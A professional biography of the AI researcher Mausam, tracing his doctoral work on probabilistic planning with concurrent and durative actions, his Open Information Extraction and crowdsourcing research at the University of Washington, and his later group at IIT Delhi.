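# Mausam: a professional biography of the IIT Delhi AI researcher

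## Education and doctoral research on planning, to 2007

Mausam, who uses a single name, is a professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, one of India's selective public engineering universities. He was the founding head of its School of Artificial Intelligence until September 2023, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected him a Fellow in 2024. His research began with automated planning and has expanded to include systems that turn text into searchable facts.

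Mausam received a B.Tech. from IIT Delhi in 2001 and a PhD from the University of Washington in Seattle in 2007, according to his *Homepage of Prof. Mausam*. His own account is the only source for the B.Tech. In AIhub's *Interview with AAAI Fellow Mausam* (2024), he recalled going to Seattle to work in another field, which he did not name. He took his first AI course there, found it more exciting and switched in about 2002. AI was not an obvious career choice at the time. He remembered the chess computer Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov as the only big success people in AI talked about, and said they joined the field because they believed in "the goal of making machines intelligent".

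Mausam's doctoral adviser, Daniel Weld, earned his PhD at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Lab in 1988. By March 2025 Weld was professor emeritus at Washington and chief scientist of Semantic Scholar, a project at the Allen Institute for AI that builds research tools for scientists, according to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Generative AI and the Future of Research Speaker Series* (2025). Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2020), credited him with roughly 200 technical papers. Several early ones dealt with planning, the problem of working out in advance which actions will reach a goal. He co-wrote papers on planning with continuous change (1994), uncertain outcomes (1995) and overlapping actions of fixed length (1999). Mausam's thesis combined uncertain outcomes, overlapping actions and time in one model. He and Weld later worked together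 on crowdsourcing, the practice of paying many people online to do small tasks.

### Markov decision processes and their limit

The thesis starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of choosing actions step by step when their outcomes are uncertain. The fullest published account of the doctoral work is a journal article by Mausam and Weld (2008), *Planning with Durative Actions in Stochastic Domains*. They define an MDP by a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a start state and a set of goal states. Ap(s) is the set of actions available in state s. Pr(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and C(s, a, s′) is the cost of that step.

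A solution is a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each state. The best policy reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost, and it follows from the Bellman equation:

J∗(s) = min over a ∈ Ap(s) of Σ over s′ ∈ S of Pr(s′ | s, a) × [ C(s, a, s′) + J∗(s′) ]

Here J∗(s) is the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal from s, and is zero if s is a goal. The bracket adds the cost of the next step to the best expected cost from the state it leads to. The sum (Σ) weights each possible next state by its probability, and "min" selects the action with the smallest total. Suppose a rover only has to calibrate its camera, and each attempt costs 1 and works half the time. Then J∗ = 0.5 × (1 + 0) + 0.5 × (1 + J∗), which gives J∗ = 2, or two attempts on average.

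In larger problems, J∗ appears on both sides of the equation for every state at once. The textbook method, value iteration, starts from a guess for each state and keeps recomputing the right-hand side until the values settle. This is slow because each extra yes-or-no feature of the world doubles the number of states. Mausam and Weld built on real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which simulates runs from the start state under the current best policy and updates only the states those runs visit.

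A standard MDP allows one action at a time, and each action lasts one time step. A Mars rover, however, can warm up and calibrate instruments while it drives, and a drive takes far longer than switching on a camera. The rover may also get lost, so nobody knows beforehand how long the drive will last. NASA researchers had pointed out in 2002 that good rover control requires reasoning about all of this together, and few planners could do it.

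### From overlapping actions to uncertain durations

Mausam's planning research began with actions that overlap in time. *Solving Concurrent Markov Decision Processes*, a 2004 report he wrote with Weld, let the planner choose a combination of actions at each step instead of a single one. Two actions cannot be combined if they need contradictory conditions, if their effects clash, or if one could interfere with what the other needs. The cost of a combination includes the resources used by all its actions but only the time of the longest one, so a rover that heats an instrument while driving saves time but not energy.

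The Bellman equation hardly changes, except that the minimum is now over combinations of actions instead of single actions. But 10 mutually compatible actions give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty combinations, and 20 give more than a million.

A planner also cannot simply combine the best single actions. Mausam and Weld proved that every action in the best combination may be a poor choice by itself. In their example, two switches still have to be turned on. The best single action flips both switches half the time and just one otherwise. If parallel actions are allowed, flipping the switches with two separate actions at once is better, because each flip works 90% of the time and both therefore work 81% of the time.

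Mausam and Weld next addressed action durations in a 2005 paper, *Concurrent Probabilistic Temporal Planning*. In its example, a rover must sample a rock and photograph a target. Extending the arm and taking the picture each take 5 time units, while sampling and calibrating the camera each take 1. Calibration works half the time, and the extended arm blocks the camera's view. The simple approach starts a batch of actions and waits for all of them to finish before starting more. If calibration fails four times before it works, this approach takes 14 units, because the first retry has to wait for the arm. The same run takes 11 units if the rover can retry while the arm is still moving.

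The saving makes the planning problem bigger, because a state must now record which actions are under way and how long each has been running. In the worst case, each action multiplies the number of states by its duration, so this toy rover's 16 states could become 400.

*Probabilistic Temporal Planning with Uncertain Durations* (Mausam and Weld, 2006) made the last extension, which allowed the durations themselves to be uncertain. If a planner starts n actions, each with m possible durations and r possible outcomes, then (m − 1)[(r + 1)ⁿ − rⁿ − 1] + rⁿ situations could follow. Five actions with ten possible durations and two outcomes each can lead to 1,922 situations, compared with 32 if they all had the same fixed duration.

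Uncertain durations also increase the number of moments at which the planner might act. *Challenges for Temporal Planning with Uncertain Durations*, a companion paper by Mausam and Weld, addresses this difficulty. They proved that, for a simple kind of action, starting new actions only at times when a running action might end does not make the best plan worse. In this simple model, an action's effects count only after it ends, and nothing may disturb the conditions it needs while it runs. They also made the stronger conjecture that the planner can usually wait until an action actually ends. In 2006 they had proved this only for uniformly distributed durations with at most two actions at once, and the 2008 article still lists it as a conjecture.

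The conjecture holds only under certain conditions, as the example of a Mars rover sending data to Earth shows. Transmission is normally quick, but a dust storm can make it very slow. Once the usual time has passed without success, the expected wait jumps, and the rover should reconsider its plan even though nothing has visibly happened.

One of Mausam and Weld's results also applied to planning without uncertainty. They used PDDL2.1, a richer, standard language for describing actions, to build a small puzzle that can be solved only by starting one action partway through another, at a moment when nothing else begins or ends. Planners that start actions only when another action begins or ends will wrongly report that the puzzle has no solution. These planners included SAPA, a well-known planner for problems without chance.

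### Pruning, sampling and replanning

The 2004 report described two ways to discard combinations that provably cannot be best. In the example of the two unlit switches, suppose that a combination of k actions costs 0.5 + 0.5k. Flipping the switches one at a time costs 2.22 on average, and allowing parallel actions can only lower that figure. Any move that must cost more than 2.22 can therefore be discarded, such as turning off a switch that is already on, which has an estimated cost of 3.

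Another test needs less computation but discards a combination only for the current round. It sets a lower bound on the combination's total cost by taking the highest estimated total cost among its actions, adding the immediate cost of the combination and subtracting the immediate costs of its actions taken singly. For "turn one switch off and flip another", the bound is 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5. Flipping both unlit switches together already has an estimated total cost of 1.69, so the planner can skip the other combination without computing its value. Both tests preserve the optimal solution, provided that the starting estimates never exceed the true costs.

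That guarantee does not hold with sampling. In most of the experiments, the planner tried 40 combinations per state, favouring those that had done well before and those built from actions that looked promising individually. It might miss the best combination, and the programmers had to add a rule to make sure it stopped.

Better starting guesses, or heuristics, also help. If at most c actions can run at once, dividing the time needed to do everything in sequence by c gives a guess that is never too high. Dividing by the average number of simultaneous actions usually gives a closer guess, but it can be too high.

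The hybrid planner uses the detailed model, in which actions overlap freely, for states that the simulated runs visit often. For rarely visited states, it falls back on the policy of starting a batch of actions and waiting for them to finish, so the rover still has a route to its goal if something unlikely happens.

The expected-duration planner was the fastest and crudest method for handling uncertain durations. It treats every action as if it takes its average time, and replans when that turns out wrong. If an action is equally likely to last anywhere from 1 to 15 units, the planner first assumes 8. If the action is still running after that, it assumes 12, then 14, then 15. A variant for cases like the dust storm uses one typical duration for the quick case and another for the slow one.

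### Speed and solution quality

All the tests used simulated problems: a rover domain adapted from a 2002 planning competition, a machine shop where parts need shaping, painting and polishing on different machines, and an artificial domain of switches. When actions could overlap but had no durations, sampling found the exact optimum in 8 of 15 problems and was never more than 0.77% off. According to the 2004 report, the gain over existing algorithms was up to two orders of magnitude.

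With fixed durations the trade was less one-sided. These are the 2008 averages over the three domains:

| Method | Speed-up over plain sampling | Time to goal (optimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1 | 1.06 |
| Sampling, maximum-concurrency guess | 1.9 | 1.03 |
| Sampling, average-concurrency guess | 2.6 | 1.03 |
| Hybrid planner | 9.7 | 1.06 |
| Start a batch and wait | 131 | 1.25 |

Waiting for each batch makes planning very fast but the plans a quarter longer. The hybrid seems to offer the best balance of speed and plan quality, though its advantage ranged from about 17-fold on the artificial problems to only twofold in the machine shop. On the largest artificial problem, which averaged 1,023 combinations per state, only the hybrid and the batch method finished within a day. The 2005 abstract describes the hybrid's plans as typically within 5% of optimal, but the averages come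 to 6.5%. This is probably because the planner's stopping test relies on an estimate that never exceeds the true cost, and sampling does not preserve that property.

The problems with uncertain durations had up to 4 million states, of which 65,536 were reachable, and as many as 18 actions. The expected-duration planner ran orders of magnitude faster than the planner that guarantees an optimal policy. For well-behaved durations, its plans took on average 0.8% longer than the optimum in the rover domain, 1.5% longer in the machine shop and 4.6% longer on the artificial problems. The overall conclusion in the 2006 paper is looser, that plans were rarely more than 35% longer than the optimum. When the optimal planner failed to finish, Mausam and Weld compared plans with the best one found, so the ratios for the hardest problems may make every method look better than it was.

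They also looked for cases where the expected-duration planner performs badly. In one, a safe plan takes 8 units of time. A riskier plan takes 5 if a certain action ends early, but that action is just as likely to last until time 9. Based on average durations, the riskier plan takes 9 units, so the planner picks the safe one. The best policy starts both plans and drops the riskier one if the action does not end early, which takes 7 units on average. Nesting this example inside itself pushes the planner's loss towards 50%, the worst case they could construct.

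In a similar machine-shop test, fetching paint was quick if it was in stock and slow if someone had to order it. The sampling planner learned to start a costlier paint job once the fetch overran. The expected-duration planner produced longer schedules, and the variant with two typical durations produced schedules between the two in length.

The methods required whole-number durations and performed poorly when durations were very unequal, since running an action of length 100 alongside one of length 1 creates a separate state for every time unit. When durations followed continuous distributions with several peaks, Mausam and Weld judged optimal planning mostly intractable for problems of any reasonable size.

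### The thesis and its reception

Mausam completed his thesis, *Stochastic Planning with Concurrent, Durative Actions*, in August 2007. NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and Weld's endowed professorship funded the work. Two months later he joined the Washington faculty in a research post that Oren Etzioni, a professor there, had offered him.

The International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), the field's main meeting, gives an annual award for outstanding doctoral theses "in any area of automated planning and scheduling". At the 2008 conference in Sydney, Matt Streeter won the award and Mausam received an honourable mention (ICAPS, 2008).

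## Research faculty at the University of Washington, 2007–2013

### A faculty post in an unfamiliar field

As he finished his doctorate, Mausam was looking for a job in industrial research and had a few good offers. He also planned to return to India eventually and teach, so his mentors advised him to take a faculty position, he told Jayadevan (2019) in *India has problems that the West does not have*. Etzioni offered him a post at the Turing Center, which worked on machine learning and language and had just received significant funding. Mausam had no background in language, but by his account the centre preferred somebody good from outside the area to somebody inside it who was "not very good". He remembers the centre starting in 2007, although Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, dates it to 2005.

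Mausam worked as a research assistant professor, a faculty position outside the tenure track that centres on research and advising students. The notice for his February 2013 talk at the University of Oregon, *Recent Advances in Open Information Extraction*, confirms his position. New PhDs seldom join the faculty of their own department, and for a couple of years neither he nor his former fellow students quite thought of him as a professor. Etzioni and Weld both mentored him, and he worked with Etzioni on extracting facts from text and with Weld on crowdsourcing. He also taught a few courses and, as he told AIhub, co-advised seven PhD students.

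### Open information extraction

Information extraction turns statements in text into structured facts that a computer can search. Traditionally, researchers chose the relations in advance, such as "is the capital of", and built an extractor for each one. This approach is little help to people who do not yet know what they are looking for, such as an intelligence analyst searching a terrorist's laptop. Open information extraction (Open IE), which Etzioni and his colleagues introduced in 2007, takes the name of each relation from the sentence itself, so it needs no fixed list.

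The software outputs tuples, each usually with two arguments and a relation phrase between them. The University of Washington project page gives this example sentence: "U.S. president Barack Obama gave his inaugural address on January 20, 2013." The software extracts (Barack Obama; is president of; U.S.) and (Barack Obama; gave; [his inaugural address, on January 20, 2013]). A search engine that indexed the first tuple could show the user who the president is without sending them to a document.

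Mausam inherited a working system, ReVerb, which Fader, Soderland and Etzioni (2011) described in *Identifying Relations for Open Information Extraction*. ReVerb used two simple constraints on verb phrases to filter out incoherent extractions. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a combined measure of accuracy and coverage, was more than double that of earlier extractors. The University of Washington team used it to extract over a billion assertions from millions of web pages.

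ReVerb found only relations expressed by a verb phrase between the two arguments, so it missed the presidency in "U.S. president Barack Obama". It also ignored context, so it extracted a belief as a fact from a sentence about early astronomers who believed that the earth is the center of the universe. Mausam, Michael Schmitz, Robert Bart, Stephen Soderland and Etzioni built OLLIE (Open Language Learning for Information Extraction) to fix both problems.

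### How OLLIE works

OLLIE relies on the observation that almost any relation can also be expressed in the plain verb form that ReVerb handles, so OLLIE can use ReVerb's output to find other ways of wording the same fact. In *Open Language Learning for Information Extraction*, Mausam, Schmitz and colleagues (2012) started with over 110,000 seed tuples, such as (Paul Annacone; is the coach of; Federer). These were high-confidence ReVerb extractions that appeared at least twice in a large web collection and had only proper nouns as arguments.

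For each seed, they retrieved every sentence that contained all its main words in some form, 18 million sentences in total. The Annacone seed might retrieve "Now coached by Annacone, Federer is winning more titles than ever." Some matches were accidental, since a seed about a Boyle born in Ireland could retrieve a sentence about another man's birth in Donegal, where the Boyles went to school. To remove such matches, they used a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, and kept a sentence only if a short path in the tree connected the seed's words. This left 4 million seed-sentence pairs. In a random sample of 100, 90 expressed the seed's fact, compared with 64 without the restriction.

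OLLIE then turned these pairs into general patterns. "Michael Webb appeared on Oprah" and "Alexander the Great advanced to Babylon" both consist of a subject, a past-tense verb, a preposition and a noun. OLLIE stores that structure without the particular verb or preposition, so it can extract relations that were never in the training data.

Other patterns are reliable only with certain words. "Federer hired Annacone as a coach" implies that Annacone is the coach, but replacing "hired" with "fired" or "considered" makes the conclusion false. Similarly, "Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates" gives a correct tuple, but applying the same pattern to "Chicago Symphony Orchestra" would wrongly make the orchestra the Symphony of Chicago. For each of these patterns, OLLIE keeps a list of the words found with it. If more than 75% of the list falls under "person" or "location" in WordNet, a dictionary organised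 by meaning, OLLIE extends the pattern to that whole class. A pattern found with "CEO", "director" and "founder" can then also apply to "chairman".

OLLIE matches the patterns against the parse of a new sentence and expands the matched words into full phrases. In a sentence about a music festival, it first matches (festival; be scheduled for; 25th), then expands "festival" to the festival's full name and "25th" to "May 25th".

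Finally, OLLIE checks the context. If the extracted statement depends on a verb of speaking or thinking, such as "said" or "believed", OLLIE adds a field naming who said or believed it. The claim about the earth is then attributed to early astronomers. A separate field records conditions, so "Romney will be elected President" keeps the clause "if he wins five key states". For cases that neither field covers, a classifier trained on 1,000 extractions lowers the confidence score when the surrounding words suggest that the sentence is not stating a fact.

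### OLLIE's results

Mausam and colleagues compared OLLIE with ReVerb and with WOE, an extractor by Fei Wu and Weld that learned its patterns from Wikipedia. They tested the systems on 300 random sentences from news, Wikipedia and a biology textbook. The news and Wikipedia sentences came from WOE's test set, so the choice of text probably did not favour OLLIE. The three systems produced 1,945 extractions, and two annotators judged whether each extracted relation was stated or implied by its sentence.

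Each system ranks its extractions by confidence. Including lower-ranked extractions increases the number of correct ones (the yield) but usually lowers the share that are correct (the precision). The area under the precision-yield curve was 2.7 times as large for OLLIE as for ReVerb, and 1.9 times as large as for WOE. At a precision of about 0.75, OLLIE found 4.4 times as many correct extractions as ReVerb and 4.8 times as many as WOE. The context check accounted for part of the gain, increasing OLLIE's area by 19%.

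The advantage was largest for relations that writers tend to mention in passing, in a noun phrase. These are the estimated numbers of correct extractions from 100 million web sentences:

| Relation | OLLIE | ReVerb | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| is capital of | 8,566 | 146 | 59 |
| is president of | 21,306 | 1,970 | 11 |
| is professor at | 8,334 | 400 | 21 |
| is scientist of | 730 | 5 | 146 |

Mausam and colleagues called this a "best case analysis" and picked the four relations to show the effect. Their claim that yield rises by two orders of magnitude for some relations depends on the last row, where ReVerb found only five examples.

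The researchers marked every related pair of noun phrases in 50 sentences by hand, and OLLIE still found only 47% of them. A leading system for semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom around each verb or noun, found 54%, and the two together found 67%. For relations expressed by nouns, which were OLLIE's speciality, OLLIE found only 13% and the other system 7%. Parsing mistakes caused about a third of OLLIE's errors.

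The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave Mausam and colleagues its ten-year test-of-time award in 2022, and Mausam accepted it in Dublin. The team had released the code under a university academic licence. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Mausum*, which misspells his name, lists a patent application for OLLIE from November 2013. Washington produced the first four versions of the Open IE software, and Mausam continued the series in Delhi.

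### Did Open IE change Google?

Mausam told Jayadevan that Google's approach to search had changed, "some because of our efforts". Google used to respond to a query with a list of documents, but by 2019 it also gave direct answers, such as the height of Mount Everest. He said that in about 2010–11, when Google was doing little information extraction, several of the researchers went there and explained the value of a system like Open IE.

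Google described the origins of its direct answers differently. In May 2012 it launched the Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things and the relationships between them. Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph* lists Freebase, Wikipedia and the CIA World Factbook among the database's public sources, and puts its size at more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts and relationships. Freebase was an open database of linked facts that Google had bought in 2010. Google's head of search, Amit Singhal, said in 2012 that the company had since expanded Freebase from 12 million entries to over 200 million, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Amit Singhal*. Google was therefore already investing in structured facts around the time of the visits.

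The announcement doesn't rule out Mausam's claim. Google said it had added to the public sources "at a much larger scale", without explaining how. It also knew the Washington group, having funded KnowItAll, the project that developed Open IE. Mausam told AIhub that Google has a licence for the software, but he is the only source for this and did not say how Google used it. The researchers may well have helped persuade people at Google that extracting facts from text was worthwhile, but there is no public evidence that Open IE supplied the Knowledge Graph's facts or led Google to build it.

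### When another answer is worth its price

Mausam's crowdsourcing research grew out of his thesis. Most of his doctoral work had been theoretical, and he wanted to see MDPs useful in practice. He found an application in online labour markets. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a customer can pay many strangers a few cents each to label a picture or choose the better of two texts. Some workers are careless or unskilled, so customers usually ask several people the same question, and the planning problem is to decide when to stop asking.

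Suppose the answer is "yes" or "no", both are equally likely at the start, and each worker is independently right 80% of the time. A worker is four times as likely to say "yes" when that is the correct answer as when it is not, so each "yes" multiplies the odds that the answer is "yes" by four, and each "no" divides them by four. One "yes" moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Two move them to 16:1, or 94%. A "yes" and a "no" cancel out, leaving the probability at 50%.

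Whether to buy another answer depends on the cost of a mistake. Say an answer costs 1 and a mistake costs 100. Stopping after one "yes" leaves a 20% chance of error, an expected loss of 20. Asking a second worker, and a third only if the first two disagree, reduces the chance of error to 10.4% and takes 1.32 extra answers on average. The expected total is then 10.4 + 1.32, or about 11.7, so the extra answers are worth buying. If a mistake costs only 10, the same plan comes to 1.04 + 1.32 = 2.36, more than the expected loss of 2 from stopping after the first answer.

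A planner that looks only one answer ahead would get the first case wrong. After one "yes", a second "yes" would not change the decision and a "no" would only produce a tie, so a second answer is useful only if the planner can then ask a third worker.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing*, a group that included Mausam and Weld, set up the general problem as a partially observable MDP (POMDP). In this version of an MDP, the planner cannot see the true state and has to work with probabilities. Here the hidden state is the correct answer and the difficulty of the question. They model a worker's accuracy as

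a(d, γ) = ½ × [1 + (1 − d)^γ]

where d is the difficulty, from 0 to 1, and γ is the worker's tendency to make mistakes. Everyone is right on the easiest questions and reduced to guessing on the hardest. A worker with γ = 1 is right 80% of the time when d = 0.4. Difficulty also links the workers' errors: if one person gets a question wrong, it is probably hard, and others are more likely to get it wrong too. Simple multiplication of odds ignores this.

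In simulations of yes-or-no questions, the planner outperformed majority voting most at medium difficulty. A simple policy was enough for easy questions, and more answers from unknown workers hardly helped on very hard ones.

### TurKontrol on Mechanical Turk

The group's planner, TurKontrol, also handled a more complicated job, in which workers write a description of a picture. One worker writes a draft, another tries to improve it, and others vote on which version is better. At each point TurKontrol can pay for another vote, pay for another improvement or submit the best version so far. It measures quality as the probability that an average diligent worker would fail to improve the text. Dai, Mausam and Weld tested TurKontrol only in simulation in *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (2010). Planning two steps ahead gave better results than planning one, and TurKontrol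 beat the fixed policy of TurKit, an existing tool for running such jobs.

Dai, Mausam and Weld (2011) then tested the approach with real workers in *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. The title plays on Amazon's slogan for Mechanical Turk. They first spent $4.50 on votes and $16.50 on improvements to estimate how accurate the workers were. With five votes, their model was about as accurate as a simple majority of 11. With all 45 usable votes, both methods were right 80% of the time.

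The main experiment used 40 new pictures and 655 workers. Each improvement to a description cost 5 cents and each vote cost 1 cent, and TurKontrol spent about 46 cents per picture. At the same cost, TurKontrol's descriptions had an average quality of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for TurKit's fixed policy. The fixed policy cost 28.7% more to match TurKontrol's quality.

TurKit's fixed policy was to ask two voters and add a third if they disagreed, which averaged about 2.45 votes in every round. TurKontrol instead bought no votes in the first two rounds, when almost any change would be an improvement, and generally bought more as the text got better and versions became harder to compare. For a photograph of the actor Gene Hackman beside a hotel toilet, TurKontrol collected six unanimous votes at a stage where TurKit used three and probably chose the wrong version.

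Other Mechanical Turk workers provided the quality scores. In an earlier check on ten descriptions, such scores were on average within 0.1 of a more laborious measure. That margin is larger than the 0.07 gap between the two policies, although random errors should partly cancel out over 40 pictures. Mausam later told Jayadevan that the AI's policies were consistently better than any human-devised policy the group had started with. The picture experiment supports this for one such policy, TurKit's.

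The 2013 article added a planner that switches between different ways of asking the same question, halving errors compared with the best earlier method. Mausam said the group had influenced other researchers but had not formally transferred the technology to a company.

### The planning book and the 2013 best paper

Mausam continued to work on planning itself. He and Andrey Kolobov, who had commented on drafts of the first two TurKontrol papers, published the book *Planning with Markov Decision Processes: An AI Perspective* in July 2012, the date given on Mausam's homepage.

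His last crowdsourcing project before leaving Washington dealt with sorting items into many overlapping categories. An existing method, Cascade, could build a good taxonomy from untrained people's work, but it needed about six times as much labour as an expert. In *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2013) redesigned Cascade's most labour-intensive step, in which workers decide which categories fit each item. With 33 categories and five workers per question, Cascade needed 165 votes per item.

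Their system, Deluge, learns which categories tend to occur together. If a worker says an item is a person, "actor" becomes more likely and "location" less so. Deluge then asks the question whose answer should remove the most uncertainty. They tested it by replaying votes they had bought on Mechanical Turk for 100 items. After 16 votes per item, Deluge reached an F-score, which combines precision with the share of correct categories found, of about 76%. Cascade reached 75% with all 165 votes. Deluge therefore saved more than 90% of the votes on each new item, but it had first learned from 99 other items with five votes on every category.

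A much simpler rule also did well. It stops collecting votes when the outcome is settled, or when the early votes all agree and are one short of settling it. With a threshold of three "yes" votes out of five, it used 69 votes per item and scored 83%.

The paper won the best paper award at HCOMP 2013, the AAAI conference on human computation (UW CSE, *Best Paper at HCOMP 2013*, 2013). Mausam had joined the IIT Delhi faculty a month before the November conference.

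## Professor at IIT Delhi: research group and collaborators since 2013

### A new group and new methods

In October 2013 Mausam joined IIT Delhi, carrying out his plan to return to India and teach. He told AIhub that he was one of the institute's first few hires in modern AI. Neural networks had just cut the error rate in recognising objects in pictures, and language researchers were starting to switch to them. When Mausam entered the field, people thought of neural networks as "black magic", and he never had much training in them. He had to learn new methods while building a new group.

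In his view, almost every AI group in the world had to start over, so a long research record suddenly counted for less. He thinks China gained the most because it already had the infrastructure.

He built the group with PhD, Master's and undergraduate students, and says that most of its papers have first-time student authors. In 2023 ACL, a leading language conference, accepted all six of the group's submissions, one of them for its secondary "Findings" volume, and EMNLP accepted four more. According to an announcement by Nishank Varshney of Aspiring Minds Research, Mausam stressed in an interview for the ML-India series that a "critical mass of serious researchers" was needed to keep students engaged. He dates the interview to April 2016, the same month the Indian government gave him a Young Faculty Research Fellowship under its Visvesvaraya PhD scheme for electronics and IT.

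### Open IE 5 and 6

At first Mausam worked on problems he had brought from Seattle, of which Open IE lasted the longest. Etzioni had moved on to other work, so Mausam took the project to Delhi, where his group released Open IE 5. It added support for extracting numerical facts and split sentences containing "and" or "or" into simpler ones before extracting anything.

Kolluru, Adlakha and colleagues, including Mausam, introduced its successor in *OpenIE6* (2020). They wanted to avoid a trade-off between speed and quality. The group's IMoJIE system generated facts one word at a time and reprocessed its earlier output before each new fact, which limited it to about three sentences per second. Systems that only labelled the words in a sentence could process 150 sentences per second, but they found each fact independently of the others and made more mistakes.

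Open IE 6 also labels words, but it does so repeatedly, filling in a grid with one column for each word and one row for each fact. It marks every word in a row as subject, relation, object or none of these. For the sentence "Rome, the capital of Italy, is known for its rich history," the first row gives (Rome; [is] the capital of; Italy) and the second gives (Rome; is known for; its rich history). The bracketed "is" is one of three words, "is", "of" and "from", that the programmers append to every input so that the software can use them where needed.

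BERT, a neural language model, processes the sentence once and turns each word into a list of numbers. A smaller network labels the first row, then adds the chosen labels to those numbers before it labels the second, so each new row depends on the facts already found. The process stops after at most five rows.

The basic version missed too many facts, so Kolluru and colleagues added penalties during training. Every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in a sentence should appear in some fact, and there should be at least as many facts with a main verb as there are main verbs in the sentence. "Obama gained popularity after Oprah endorsed him for the presidency" has two main verbs, so it needs at least two such facts. Other penalties apply when the network puts two main verbs in one relation or repeats the same verb in many facts. The penalties don't slow the finished system. A second grid network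 finds lists joined by "and" or "or" and splits them, which does take time.

| System | Sentences per second | CaRB | CaRB, one-to-one | OIE16-C | Wire57-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open IE 5 | 3.1 | 48.0 | 42.7 | 59.9 | 35.4 |
| IMoJIE | 2.6 | 53.5 | 41.4 | 56.8 | 36.0 |
| Open IE 6 without splitting | 142 | 54.0 | 42.8 | 59.2 | 36.8 |
| Open IE 6 | 31.7 | 52.7 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 40.0 |

The last four columns are F-scores under different rules for matching a system's facts to a reference list. Splitting raises three of the scores and lowers the one on CaRB, a benchmark from Mausam's group. Because the scores disagreed, two of the researchers judged the output for 100 sentences with conjunctions, without knowing which version had produced it. They counted 222 correct facts with splitting and 131 without, at almost the same precision.

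In February 2019, Mausam told Jayadevan that the best Open IE system came from his lab. The figures from 2020 partly support this claim, since Open IE 5 beat the other systems of the time under two of the four scoring rules.

Unlike OLLIE, Open IE 6 does not record who holds a belief, so from "She believes aliens will destroy the Earth" it extracts "aliens will destroy the Earth" as a fact. Missing context of this kind made up 10% of the errors in a sample of 50 sentences. According to a brochure from Yardi ScAI, the AI school that Mausam later headed, versions 5 and 6 of Open IE were downloaded more than 16,000 times in total.

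### His view of Indian research in 2019

IIT Delhi awarded Mausam its Jai Gupta Chair in February 2019. In his interview with Jayadevan that month, he described the difficulties of doing AI research in India, which he thought any country in a similar position would face.

India had a huge number of students, but few of them did research there, and the best IIT graduates usually left for the top universities abroad. Professors at other places had to "find more diamonds in the rough". Funding came in small amounts from many sources, and chasing it took time that Western researchers could spend on their work. The acknowledgements for Open IE 6, for example, list grants from IBM, Google, Bloomberg and the online pharmacy 1MG, as well as Mausam's chair and government fellowship.

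Mausam also could not spend $100,000 on a dataset for the whole world to use and cite, as a university like Stanford could. But he thought researchers in India had one advantage, because they could choose to work on problems the West does not have. The group's research on Assamese and Bhojpuri, languages with little material for training AI, fits that approach well.

### Rules to make up for scarce data

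Mausam also researched how to cope with the shortage of data. He estimated that he could afford $1,000 for about 10,000 labels on a new task, but not $100,000 every time. He and Parag Singla, a colleague at IIT Delhi, looked for ways to make up for the missing data with human knowledge. An expert writes down rules that any correct answer must obey, and the network learns from both the rules and the examples.

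The method appears in a 2019 paper by Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues, *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints*. Training works on this quantity:

L(w, λ) = loss(w) + Σ over k of λₖ × hₖ(w)

Here w stands for the network's weights, loss(w) for its errors on the labelled examples, and hₖ(w) for the amount by which its predictions break rule k. λₖ is the penalty rate for breaking that rule. Training alternates between raising each rule's penalty rate in proportion to the violations and adjusting the weights for a number of steps to reduce the total. With older methods, a person had to search for a good penalty rate by trial and error.

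The rules have to work with probabilities because a network outputs probabilities. Suppose a rule requires any word labelled as an organisation to be a noun or a preposition. If the network gives a word an 80% chance of being an organisation and a 50% chance of being a noun or preposition, the rule counts as (1 − 0.8) + 0.5 = 0.7 true, and the violation is 0.3. This calculation does not need the correct labels, so the network can also be trained to follow the rules on unlabelled text, which costs almost nothing.

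Results varied a lot by task. In semantic role labelling, training with the rules raised the F-score from 63.0 to 66.2 when the network had only 1% of the usual training data, and from 76.0 to 77.2 with 10%. A simpler method, which kept the ordinary training and enforced some of the rules on the trained network's output, scored 67.9 with 1% of the data. Using both methods raised that to 68.7.

The evidence for the method is much stronger on a task that sorts people, places and things into more than 1,000 types, some of which exclude each other (a library cannot be a camera). With 5% of the data, the rules raised the average precision from 68.6% to 80.1% and cut violations from 22,715 to 25. With labels for 10% of the data and the rest unlabelled, the network scored 83.8%, slightly more than the 82.8% it reached with every label. Nandwani and colleagues suspect that the labels explain the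 difference, since they broke the rules more than 600,000 times.

### Materials papers and biopsies

Mausam chose some projects because of a collaborator's expertise. He works with materials scientists, including N. M. Anoop Krishnan of IIT Delhi, on extracting information from research papers. The aim, according to the Yardi ScAI brochure, is to build the world's largest repository of materials and their properties. Much of this information is in tables, which often list each sample's ingredients and their proportions. *DiSCoMaT*, one of the project's papers, is about extracting those compositions, judging by its title on Underline's *Mausam* page. It uses distant supervision, in which training labels come from matching text to existing records, so nobody has to label each table by hand.

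Mausam also collaborates with doctors at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in New Delhi. To diagnose coeliac disease, a pathologist can count the lymphocytes, which are immune cells, and the epithelial cells of the lining in a biopsy of the small intestine. By this criterion, 25 or more lymphocytes per 100 epithelial cells indicate coeliac disease. Counting is tedious, and pathologists often disagree.

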